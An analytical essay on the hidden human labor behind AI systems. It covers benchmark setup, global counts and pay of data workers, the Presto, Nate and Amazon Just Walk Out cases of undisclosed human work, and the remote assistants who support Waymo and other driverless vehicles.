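Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems, also leave out setup work, which gives ethnographers a good reply to critics who prefer test scores to fieldwork. A report that an agent completed 76 of 100 tasks may not mention who prepared the files, repaired the broken tasks or restarted the failed runs. The eye disease models that Sambasivan and colleagues heard about had performed well on clean images but later failed because of dust. Someone who had visited a clinic might have warned the developers about it.

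This is a reason to describe the setup and to test a system under ordinary conditions. The score still has meaning, because preparation can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Opening a noodle packet in advance does part of the cooking for a robot, but any cook might expect the stove to be plugged in.

A combined study would use fieldwork to find out what people do for a system, then experiments to measure how much each kind of help matters. For a cooking robot, observers would spend several weeks recording everything people did for it, from taping the floor to catching it when it stumbled. They would also interview the staff, who might mention help the observers had missed. Evaluators might then run the robot 50 times with an operator and opened packets, 50 times with only the opened packets, 50 times with only the operator, and 50 times with neither.

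Suppose a later version of the robot succeeds 48 times with both the operator and opened packets, 40 times with only the opened packets, 46 times with only the operator, and 3 times with neither. An evaluator who removed only the operator would wrongly conclude that the robot could nearly manage alone, when it could manage without the operator only because someone had already opened the packets. The evaluator might never have thought to test this if an ethnographer hadn't seen an engineer opening noodles off camera.

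Before starting, the team would need to get permission to publish the results. It would also need to choose robots from a list of products in use, not just those whose makers volunteered. It should repeat the same tests on each new version, since the results could be out of date within months.

Parts of such a study already exist for data work. Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited Protagonists*, combined a survey of Latin American data workers with in-depth interviews. *How do platforms pay data workers?* goes further by using the platform Remotasks' own records of the hours, work quality, bonuses and payments of every Venezuelan worker in one program. The researchers compared these records with interviews with former workers. Researchers can use such records to check whether a complaint about missing pay was typical, but not to learn how the labels affected a model.

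## Surveys and counts of the people who do data work

Remotasks' records cover the Venezuelans in one program, but nobody keeps such records for data workers worldwide, so any total is an estimate. Published estimates range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

The largest count comes from the World Bank. *Working without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labor force. Most of them are not data workers. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) notes that the term covers freelancing as well as small online tasks, so it includes people who run a shop's marketing from home. Even the World Bank's category for small tasks includes filling in surveys as well as tagging images,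 according to The National (2023).

Datta and colleagues estimated the lower figure, the number of different people who had registered on gig work platforms, using data from the platforms' websites and the traffic to them. *Working Without Borders*, the World Bank's slides about the study, says this method leaves out China. The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 countries and counts everyone equally, regardless of how many hours they worked. About 133 million people counted as "main" gig workers because they worked at least 20 hours a week for more than a quarter of their income, or 10 to 19 hours for more than half of it. The other 70% or so of the 435 million met neither condition.

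In 2025, a union of workers at Google's parent company (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The report estimates that the companies building the largest AI models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers, but says public data is too thin for an exact count.

### Five million experts, or thirty thousand

Data companies publish much larger numbers. Mercor co-founder Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But according to 凤凰网, Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

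Mercor's revenue suggests that its regular workforce is closer to 30,000 people than to five million. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), which summarizes a report by the news site The Information. The contractors' share, roughly $410 million, would give five million people only $82 each for the six months, but it would give 30,000 people about $525 each per week, which is believable for skilled part-time work. Most of the five million have probably signed up, or done a job at some point, without working regularly.

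Estimates for Surge, one of Mercor's main competitors, differ just as widely. Its founder, Edwin Chen, estimated in 2025 that it worked with more than a million contractors, according to AI Engineer. The investment research firm Sacra puts the number at about 50,000.

Turnover can explain part of such gaps. If a company needs 10,000 people at a time and each stays for three months, it will use 40,000 in a year. Some stay for much less time. The former content marketer whom 凤凰网 interviewed had worked for two days when Mercor paused the project, which it then canceled.

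Adding up the companies' own figures would not produce a reliable total either. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, links Google and Microsoft to 15 data vendors each. A worker with accounts at three of those vendors would be counted three times, and a Venezuelan family sharing one account, as some of Posada's interviewees did, would be counted once.

Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes a map by Cunyan Ma, a student there, that connects 13 labeling companies with 141 customers and with work sites in 31 countries. The map doesn't count workers. Ma says it isn't comprehensive, and that most of what anyone knows about data workers is anecdotal.

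### Education and hourly pay

Surveys of pay are more useful than the global totals because they at least draw on data workers' own answers. The International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed data workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports that about 55% of those surveyed in India and up to half of those in Kenya had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the best-paid work, in which lawyers, bankers and programmers train AI models at rates that reach $150 an hour or more.

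| Workers | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, outsourcing firms and online platforms | $1.10 | ILO surveys, 2022–23 |
| India, outsourcing firms | $2.20 | ILO surveys, 2022–23 |
| India, online platforms | $3.90 | ILO surveys, 2022–23 |
| United States, part-time employees | $14.60 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| United States, independent contractors | $20.50 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
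| United States, full-time employees | $21.00 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Copywriters recruited for Mercor | From $45 (advertised) | 凤凰网 |
| Specialists on expert platforms | Up to $150 or more | bianet |

Platform workers in India earned 77% more per hour than workers at outsourcing firms, which is surprising because outsourcing firms usually give workers formal contracts and platforms don't. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* doesn't say how many people answered the ILO's questions, so it is hard to judge how precise these averages are. The averages are also several years old, though pay in Kenya may not have changed much. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that labelers there often earn only a few dollars a day.

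An hourly rate can overstate what people earn because it leaves out unpaid waiting. Across the whole American sample, the median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay would average $11.76 an hour.

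The sample may not be typical. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and people afraid of breaking a nondisclosure agreement less likely. The largest groups worked for the vendors Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the survey is better evidence about people who rate search results and chatbot answers than about $150-an-hour specialists.

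Some of the answers are also relevant to data quality. Among workers who had a set time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been properly trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't check these opinions against the labels, but the responses give developers a reason to do so.

### More money, fewer general raters

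Spending on data has grown quickly. Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI took in $870 million (TBPN Digest, 2025). *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge's 2025 revenue as $1.4 billion. Mercor has grown faster still. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to more than $2 billion a year. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build large general-purpose models.

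Much of this money now goes to professionals who write tasks and grading criteria rather than to general raters. 凤凰网 explains that chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for much real work, and that the industry feared progress would stall.

Snorkel AI began in 2019 with software that reduced the work of labeling data. In 2025 it switched to selling finished datasets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of experts to write training tasks, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Snorkel's grading criteria for a single task can run to several pages. When two human reviewers score the same answer differently, the company takes this as a sign that the criteria are inconsistent and revises them. By September 2026 its revenue was running at $375 million a year.

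None of this proves that people are working more hours. A million dollars buys about 67,000 hours of rating at $15 an hour, but only about 6,700 hours of expert work at $150 an hour. A developer that switched entirely from rating to expert work could spend ten times as much without buying any more hours.

Some of the money spent on AI training data doesn't go to data workers. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that sells real business records, written by employees doing their ordinary jobs, for training AI agents. Mercor also expects to keep a larger share of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its services. 茄子 reports that this share, its gross margin, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company forecasts 56% by 2030. Contractors are by far its largest direct cost, so it seems to expect less human work per dollar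 of sales.

Layoffs are weak evidence that machines are replacing data workers, because employers let people go for other reasons too. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who were helping to train Google's Gemini model, but AFP (2025) reports that this followed complaints about pay. Sama, which once labeled data for Meta and OpenAI, is closing down and blames lawsuits, according to a letter to its creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Its former customers may have hired someone else. Expert work isn't secure either. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale AI cut jobs in December 2026 on the team that serves the leading AI companies.

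Developers are clearly paying more for human input than they were two years ago. It is an open question whether they are buying more hours of it, and the answer may differ between image labeling in Nairobi and legal work in New York.

### Automated decisions and human moderators

Content moderation presents a similar problem, because a platform's use of automation and the size of its human workforce are each hard to interpret without the other. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report both how they use automated moderation and how many people moderate content for them in each EU language.

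A platform could truthfully report that automation had risen while a union truthfully reported that the moderation workforce had grown. Suppose a platform makes 10 million moderation decisions a month and software makes 80% of them, which leaves 2 million for people. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* mentions moderators who have to handle a task every 50 seconds. At that pace, a person working eight hours a day for 20 days a month makes 11,520 decisions, so the platform needs about 174 moderators. If two years later it makes 50 million decisions a month and software makes 95% of them, people decide 2.5 million cases and the platform needs about 217 moderators, a quarter more than before.

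The share of automated decisions also depends on what the platform counts. If a moderator bans a violent video and software then recognizes and removes 10,000 copies, the platform can report 10,000 automated decisions and one human one. The software removed the copies without help, but it had a much easier job than the moderator, who had to decide whether the video broke the rules. An increase in simple spam could also raise the automated share, even if the software had become no better at recognizing satire or threats.

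### Data workers who use AI

Counts of hours assume that a person is doing the work. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize the abstracts of medical papers, recorded their keystrokes, and used a program that tries to recognize machine-written text. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

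A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the use of these models at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half. In both studies, workers wrote short summaries, which chatbots already did well in 2023. The results can't be applied to people who draw boxes around pedestrians, or to today's much better models, which more workers might use and which would be harder to detect.

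A worker who pastes in a chatbot's summary without reading it contributes almost nothing, but this counts as one paid task, just as it would if the worker had checked the summary against the paper and fixed two errors. A developer who buys "human" text may therefore be training a new model partly on an older model's output.

Data companies use AI openly for other parts of the job. 凤凰网 reports that an AI called Melvin interviews applicants to Mercor, and Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. That ratio leaves out the contractors, who receive most of Mercor's revenue, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the work.

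### Labor per task

Total labor can rise while the labor behind each task falls, because the total is the labor per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose a company pays for 2,000 hours of labeling to train a translation model, which then translates a million documents. That is 7.2 seconds of human work per document. The company pays for 4,000 hours for the next version, which translates ten million documents. The total has doubled, but the labor per document has dropped to 1.44 seconds.

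Neither figure measures operational autonomy, though critics of AI companies can cite the first and the companies can cite the second. If the first version had translated ten million documents instead of one million, its labor per document would have fallen from 7.2 seconds to 0.72, but its weights would have been the same and it would have been no more autonomous.

Rising totals don't show that a system is becoming more dependent on people. As models improve, developers need harder training tasks and more expensive people to write them. A company might spend more on experts every year because its models can already do the easier work alone.

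A rival translation service might also use an average of 7.2 seconds of labor per document. Its software translates everything, and for six documents in every hundred, an operator spends two minutes correcting serious mistakes before the customer sees them. Without its operators, this service would send out those six bad translations, while the first company's translations don't depend on anyone still being at work.

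## Cases in which hidden workers did the machine's job

A customer can't tell a good translation that software produced alone from one that an operator has corrected. Audiences likewise couldn't tell that a person was operating the Mechanical Turk, Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess automaton of 1770. It amazed crowds around the world for decades before the hoax was exposed, according to Gizmodo's *10 Modern ‘Mechanical Turks’*. Anyone who posts a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace knows that a person will do it, but a company that buys work there can still mislead its own customers by presenting it as the output of software.

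Gizmodo also mentions the "automated" machines that employers brought into the English clothing trade in the early 1800s, which needed children to operate them. Most modern cases are more like those machines than like the chess player, because the technology did part of the job.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in California, sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-throughs. Presto told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found this claim false.

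According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), speech recognition software turned a customer's spoken order into text on the screen of a worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker read the text and entered the order, and software then turned the confirmation into speech. In the original version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, people entered every order. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders without a worker, but workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December.

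A Presto executive complained to colleagues in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". This was slightly exaggerated, since software did transcribe what customers said. But a person still had to work out what the customer wanted, which can be the hard part when someone orders a burger without pickles, adds a second one and then changes the drink.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. An order entered by a worker in the Philippines counted as one without intervention if nobody at the restaurant touched it, so the rate could exceed 95% even if people entered every order. Some of Presto's figures came from restaurants using another company's technology, which also relied on human agents to some extent. Presto later published an average for its own technology, which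 was 85% by the same definition.

Presto corrected its account in three stages, and only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it said that this figure covered only the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that workers were involved in every order at most of the others. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but, after considering the company's finances, imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

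The 70% figure may overstate how much help the newer version needed. Presto's later chief executive, Lefevre, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the agents stepped in too often, which made the AI look less efficient than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders. Lefevre had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound, because when a worker takes over early, no one can find out whether the software would have handled the order.

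Verdict Foodservice reports that Presto then introduced Pure AI, a version that has no remote agents and passes orders it can't process to a restaurant employee. A restaurant could use this version to judge what the software does alone, but only if it knew how many orders the software passed to staff and how many of the rest were wrong.

### Nate's one-tap checkout

Nate, a New York start-up founded in 2018, offered an app that was supposed to buy anything from any online shop with a single tap. When a user pressed "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, AI would select the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand, and that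 the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Other workers were in Romania, according to Fortune (2025).

These are allegations, and Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first case about false AI claims to proceed toward trial instead of settling. As of June 2026, the court expected pretrial motions in September and had scheduled a conference for November 5.

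If the allegations are true, the investors were deceived even though they asked a good question. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), from a parallel civil case, describes an investor who asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". In February 2020 Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The investor's employee also made a test purchase, and it seemed to work. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at that time.

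The complaint also describes how Saniger hid the manual work. Engineers had to stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those orders promptly. Most of Nate's employees didn't know how little the software did, because Saniger allegedly told the engineers not to discuss it with them. Prosecutors say he also restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret.

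Investors put about $34 million into Nate in a funding round that closed in June 2021. That same month, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". In the fall, Nate began using bots, simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been prepared for. Saniger's presentation to investors had warned that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. According to the SEC, Nate's bots nevertheless completed a significant portion of the orders without manual work. It would still have been false to say that advanced AI had placed those orders.

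In June 2022, a report in The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate couldn't raise more money after that. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods and leave without checking out. Cameras and weight sensors record what each person picks up, software works out the bill, and the receipt arrives later. The Information reported in 2023, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, that in May 2022 the system "required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales". Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

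Reporter Theo Wayt later recalled in The Information that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labeling images and video to train the software and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but accepted that they did both kinds of work.

Few people noticed the article when it appeared. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from the 30 American grocery stores that used it, and a new version of the old story spread widely, in which people in India watched shoppers live. Wayt called the episode a telling example of how online media distort information. In PYMNTS's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot*, an Amazon spokesperson called the idea of reviewers watching live "misleading and inaccurate".

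Amazon's representatives gave differing accounts. Jon Jenkins, an executive on the team that runs the system, said in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* that the claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis". Amazon stated on its website that its staff label data and that algorithms produce the receipts automatically. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that staff label video to train the software and also check some shopping trips before the customer gets a receipt, mainly when the software can't determine with confidence who took what. Asked about the 700 reviews, Kumar said the number "sounds high". He said staff had labeled a large share of the early transactions in big stores, but not while the receipts were being prepared. He also said that people check a small share of receipts,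 but declined to give a figure.

The figure of 700 may include several reviews of the same complicated shopping trip, so it doesn't mean that people reviewed 70% of sales. It also doesn't show when the reviews took place, which affects what kind of labor they were. Someone who labels Monday's video on Thursday, after the receipts have gone out, is doing training labor. But if a receipt has to wait until a reviewer decides whether the shopper took one yogurt or two, the reviewer is giving live human help, even though the shopper has gone home and the reviewer is watching a recording. Even if Amazon is right that nobody watched shoppers live, that doesn't settle how much the system depended on people.

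The company's internal target of cutting reviews to 20 to 50 per 1,000 sales suggests that it saw reviews as a running cost that grows with each sale. This fits receipt checking better than a temporary effort to train the software, but it isn't decisive, because labeling also costs money.

Even if every review took place before the customer got a receipt, the software might have been right most of the time. Suppose reviewers check 700 of 1,000 receipts and change 40. If the 300 unchecked receipts are also correct, the software would have got 960 right on its own. Amazon could clear up much of the dispute by publishing how many receipts its reviewers change.

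Sources also disagree about why Amazon removed the system from grocery stores. Kumar told Del Rey that people on big shopping trips want to see a running total, and that the system costs more in larger stores. Retail Insight Network says that Amazon gave up because the labeling took too much work for too little improvement. These explanations overlap, since an Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that the planned changes to store layouts would have required significant retraining.

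The technology suited smaller shops better. Jenkins said that small stores with nearly identical layouts needed little or no human intervention. In April 2024, about 140 shops and concession stands owned by other companies used Just Walk Out. By January 2026, when Amazon announced that it was closing its own Go and Fresh stores, more than 360 did. Fortune (2026) presents this growth as a success that came out of a failed chain of stores. The growth fits Jenkins's account, but Amazon could also have expanded while still using many reviewers and passing their cost on to the shops.

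### Stopgaps, checks and training data

Whether hidden human work is fraud depends on what the company tells people about it. A company can honestly tell customers that people are filling in for unfinished software, as 1X did with its household robot NEO, or it can lie about the same arrangement. The SEC accuses Saniger of deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly. Its findings against Presto are milder because they rest on a rule that a company can break through negligence. Sorting the cases by the purpose of the human work, rather than by whether there was fraud, is more useful for judging what the machines could do.

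| Purpose of the work | Example | Effect on operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap: people do the task until software can | Presto's agents entering every order; Nate's contractors, if the charges are true | Large, because the task doesn't get done without them |
| Quality checking: people confirm or correct the software's result | Just Walk Out staff checking uncertain receipts | Depends on how often they change a result before the customer gets it |
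| Collecting training data: people label real transactions to improve later versions | Just Walk Out staff labeling video of past shopping trips | None on the version in use, if the customer already has the result |

Companies have a reason to describe workers who fill in for an unfinished machine as quality checkers, because that sounds more reassuring. Presto's October 2023 filing said that its human agents ensured orders were accurate enough. But the SEC found that the original version of its system "was not capable of processing orders" without them. Someone who had read only the filing might have thought the agents just corrected occasional mistakes.

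Human labor meant as a stopgap may also become permanent. Prosecutors say that Nate bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never consistently complete purchases. Presto made more progress. People at first entered every order, and later entered about 70% of orders in the test restaurants.

A Presto agent's correction could both help the customer and serve as training data, as could a NEO operator's session. The correction counts against the autonomy of the version that made the mistake, but not against that of a later version that gets such orders right without human help.

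### What an exposed case can prove

One case is enough to refute a claim about a particular product, but not a claim about all such products. If people entered every order, Presto Voice did not eliminate human order taking, however well other companies' systems worked. Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with older frauds, including that of Nikola, an electric truck maker whose promotional video seemed to show a prototype driving along a road when it was actually rolling down a slope. The video was good evidence against Nikola, but not evidence about whether other companies' electric trucks worked.

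These cases also show how little can be learned by watching a product work. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that a shopping app is automatic and that hidden workers run it. A test purchase succeeds 95% of the time if the app is automatic and 98% of the time if workers do the buying. After one successful purchase, the probability that the app is automatic is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.98} \approx 49\%$$

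The purchase gave the investor almost no evidence of automation, because it was likely to succeed whether software or a worker placed the order. Timing it would help more. Saniger allegedly told an investor that Nate took an average of ten seconds per order, and the SEC says manual processing would have taken much longer. If an automatic app finishes within ten seconds 90% of the time and a worker does so 5% of the time, one purchase that fast raises the probability that the app is automatic from 50% to about 95%. Similarly, a robot's smooth movement in a staged demonstration is little evidence of who or what is controlling it.

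### Why the cases give no rate for the industry

A list of exposed companies can't show how common hidden workers are. Suppose 1,000 companies sell services as automated, and journalists and regulators expose 20 that secretly rely on people. The list would be the same whether those 20 were the only ones or 400 companies did it and one in twenty was caught.

These cases are an unusual group because of how they became public. Investigators looked into Presto and Nate because of what the companies had told investors, so a company that misled only its customers would have been less likely to attract their attention. Public interest also affected how widely cases were reported. The facts about Just Walk Out hardly changed between May 2023 and April 2024, but the first report got almost no attention and the later stories spread worldwide. Wayt thought that people had been too impressed by AI in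 2023 to be skeptical, and that by 2024 they were eager to attack it. The number of famous cases would have risen during that year even if no company had changed its behavior.

Not every false claim about AI involves hidden workers. Quinn Emanuel describes two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 for claiming AI abilities they didn't have. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, went to prison after the SEC accused him of inventing results for software that was supposed to detect fake ad views. According to the SEC, Kubient hadn't analyzed any real data, so no secret team was doing the software's job. Such companies made misleading claims about AI, but they don't belong with Presto in a count of hidden workforces.

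### An audit that could provide one

To estimate how often products sold as automated rely on hidden workers, auditors would need to choose products at random from a list that includes ones nobody suspects, then examine each company's transaction records. They should pick the transactions themselves, since a company could prepare its demonstrations and give known visitors special treatment, as Nate allegedly did. They should also check payments to contractors, because paying hundreds of people to enter orders would cast doubt on a company's claim to be 95% automatic.

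Each company would have to report the same figures:

- the share of tasks in which any person, anywhere, acted before the customer got the result;
- the share in which that person did the task or changed the result, and not just confirmed it;
- the error rate when the software works without those people.

Counting human involvement anywhere would have ruled out Presto's method, which counted only restaurant staff. Separating the results workers changed from those they only confirmed would answer the main question about Just Walk Out. Companies should also report each version of a system separately, since Presto's 70% figure applied to a few test restaurants while people were entering every order at most of the others. Labeling that staff do after the customer has the result should be reported separately, because it affects only later versions.

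A voluntary audit would probably miss many of the companies that most need examining. Suppose auditors choose 200 products, and the makers of 60 refuse to take part. Of the other 140, auditors find that 15 depend on people for most tasks. The rate for the whole sample could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 60 do, to 37.5%, if all of them do. A regulator with the power to demand records could narrow that range. The Presto case suggests that even the prospect of an investigation can get a company to publish figures it had withheld.

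## Driverless cars and their remote assistants

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts tried to get figures like these from seven companies that build driverless vehicles. He sent them 14 questions, including one about how often their staff step in to help a vehicle. All seven replied, but none answered that question. They did explain that these staff give live help rather than label street images for training.

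### From a doubtful scene to an answer

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link, much as NEO's operator moves the robot's arms. In remote assistance, the person only gives information or advice, and the vehicle's software does the driving. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

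Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest of these services in the United States. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, when a car's software finds a scene ambiguous, the car sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to an available agent trained in that kind of question. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer. Meanwhile, the software keeps control of the car and continues working on the problem. Waymo says the software finds the answer before the agent does in the "vast majority" of cases. If the agent answers first, the software checks the advice against current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

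The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent's next request may come from a different car. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

Some requests need very little judgment, such as whether a car is clean enough for the next passenger. Others need more. When something blocks a pickup area, a car running Motional's driving software may stop and propose a plan, and the agent can approve it or suggest two lane changes instead. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to the companies that the difference between operating a vehicle and giving it specific directives "can be difficult to discern". This is a fair point, because an agent who picks a path around a fire engine makes a decision that a human driver would normally make, even though the software turns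 the wheel. Confirming that a traffic light is out is also live human help, but that agent only supplies a fact and does much less of the driving task.

### Who can move a vehicle, and from where

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely on the road. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The car must be stopped when the operator takes over, and it can't go faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

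*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven companies using their letters and later correspondence. Each delay in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the staff.

| Company | Can staff move the vehicle directly? | Where the staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
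| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Only with the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

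Waymo's staff in the Philippines attracted the most attention. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed their existence at a Senate hearing on February 4, the day after Markey sent his letters. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one, and Waymo gives its more complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, only to staff in the United States.

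Markey's office argues that distance makes advice more dangerous because the agent may see an outdated picture. It cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving worse, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe. A quarter-second delay matters a great deal for steering because a car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in that time. Advice takes much longer. If an agent needs five seconds to study a scene and respond, a car that kept moving at 30 mph would travel 220 feet, and an extra tenth of a second of transmission delay from Manila or Michigan would add about four feet. The main protection against outdated advice is that the car can stop and wait, or check the advice against its own sensors before acting on it.

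### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

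Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American license and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain it. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus had its signals on when the car stopped, and even a picture a second or two old would probably have shown them.

The incident is stronger evidence on another of the office's points. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That may work well when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. But advice matters most when the car needs a fact that its software couldn't establish, and there the safeguard works less well because the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

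Although the car had already stopped, it might have reached the wrong answer by itself after a few more seconds without help. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo had recalled the cars for a software update in December. One wrong answer from an assistant doesn't show whether the assistants prevent more violations than they cause. Investigators would need to know what the car would have done in each case without an assistant's answer.

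### What about 70 agents could do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to test the suspicion that hidden people are driving the cars. In February 2026, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week, with about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

A week has 168 hours, so 70 agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 agent-hours. Dividing four million miles by that number gives about 340 miles per agent-hour, which is farther than anyone could drive in an hour on city streets.

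The same figures put an upper limit on how much of the driving the agents could attend to. Waymo doesn't give the cars' average speed, but 15 mph is a reasonable assumption for city traffic. Four million miles would then take about 267,000 hours. If each agent handled one car at a time and never took a second off, the share of driving time with an agent's attention would be

$$\frac{11{,}760}{267{,}000} \approx 4.4\%$$

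At an average of 10 mph the limit would be 2.9%, and at 25 mph it would be 7.4%. On any of these assumptions, no one was attending to the cars for more than 90% of their driving time. The true share of attended time must be lower than the limit, because agents wait between requests and some of the 70 were on the team that deals with police and tow trucks.

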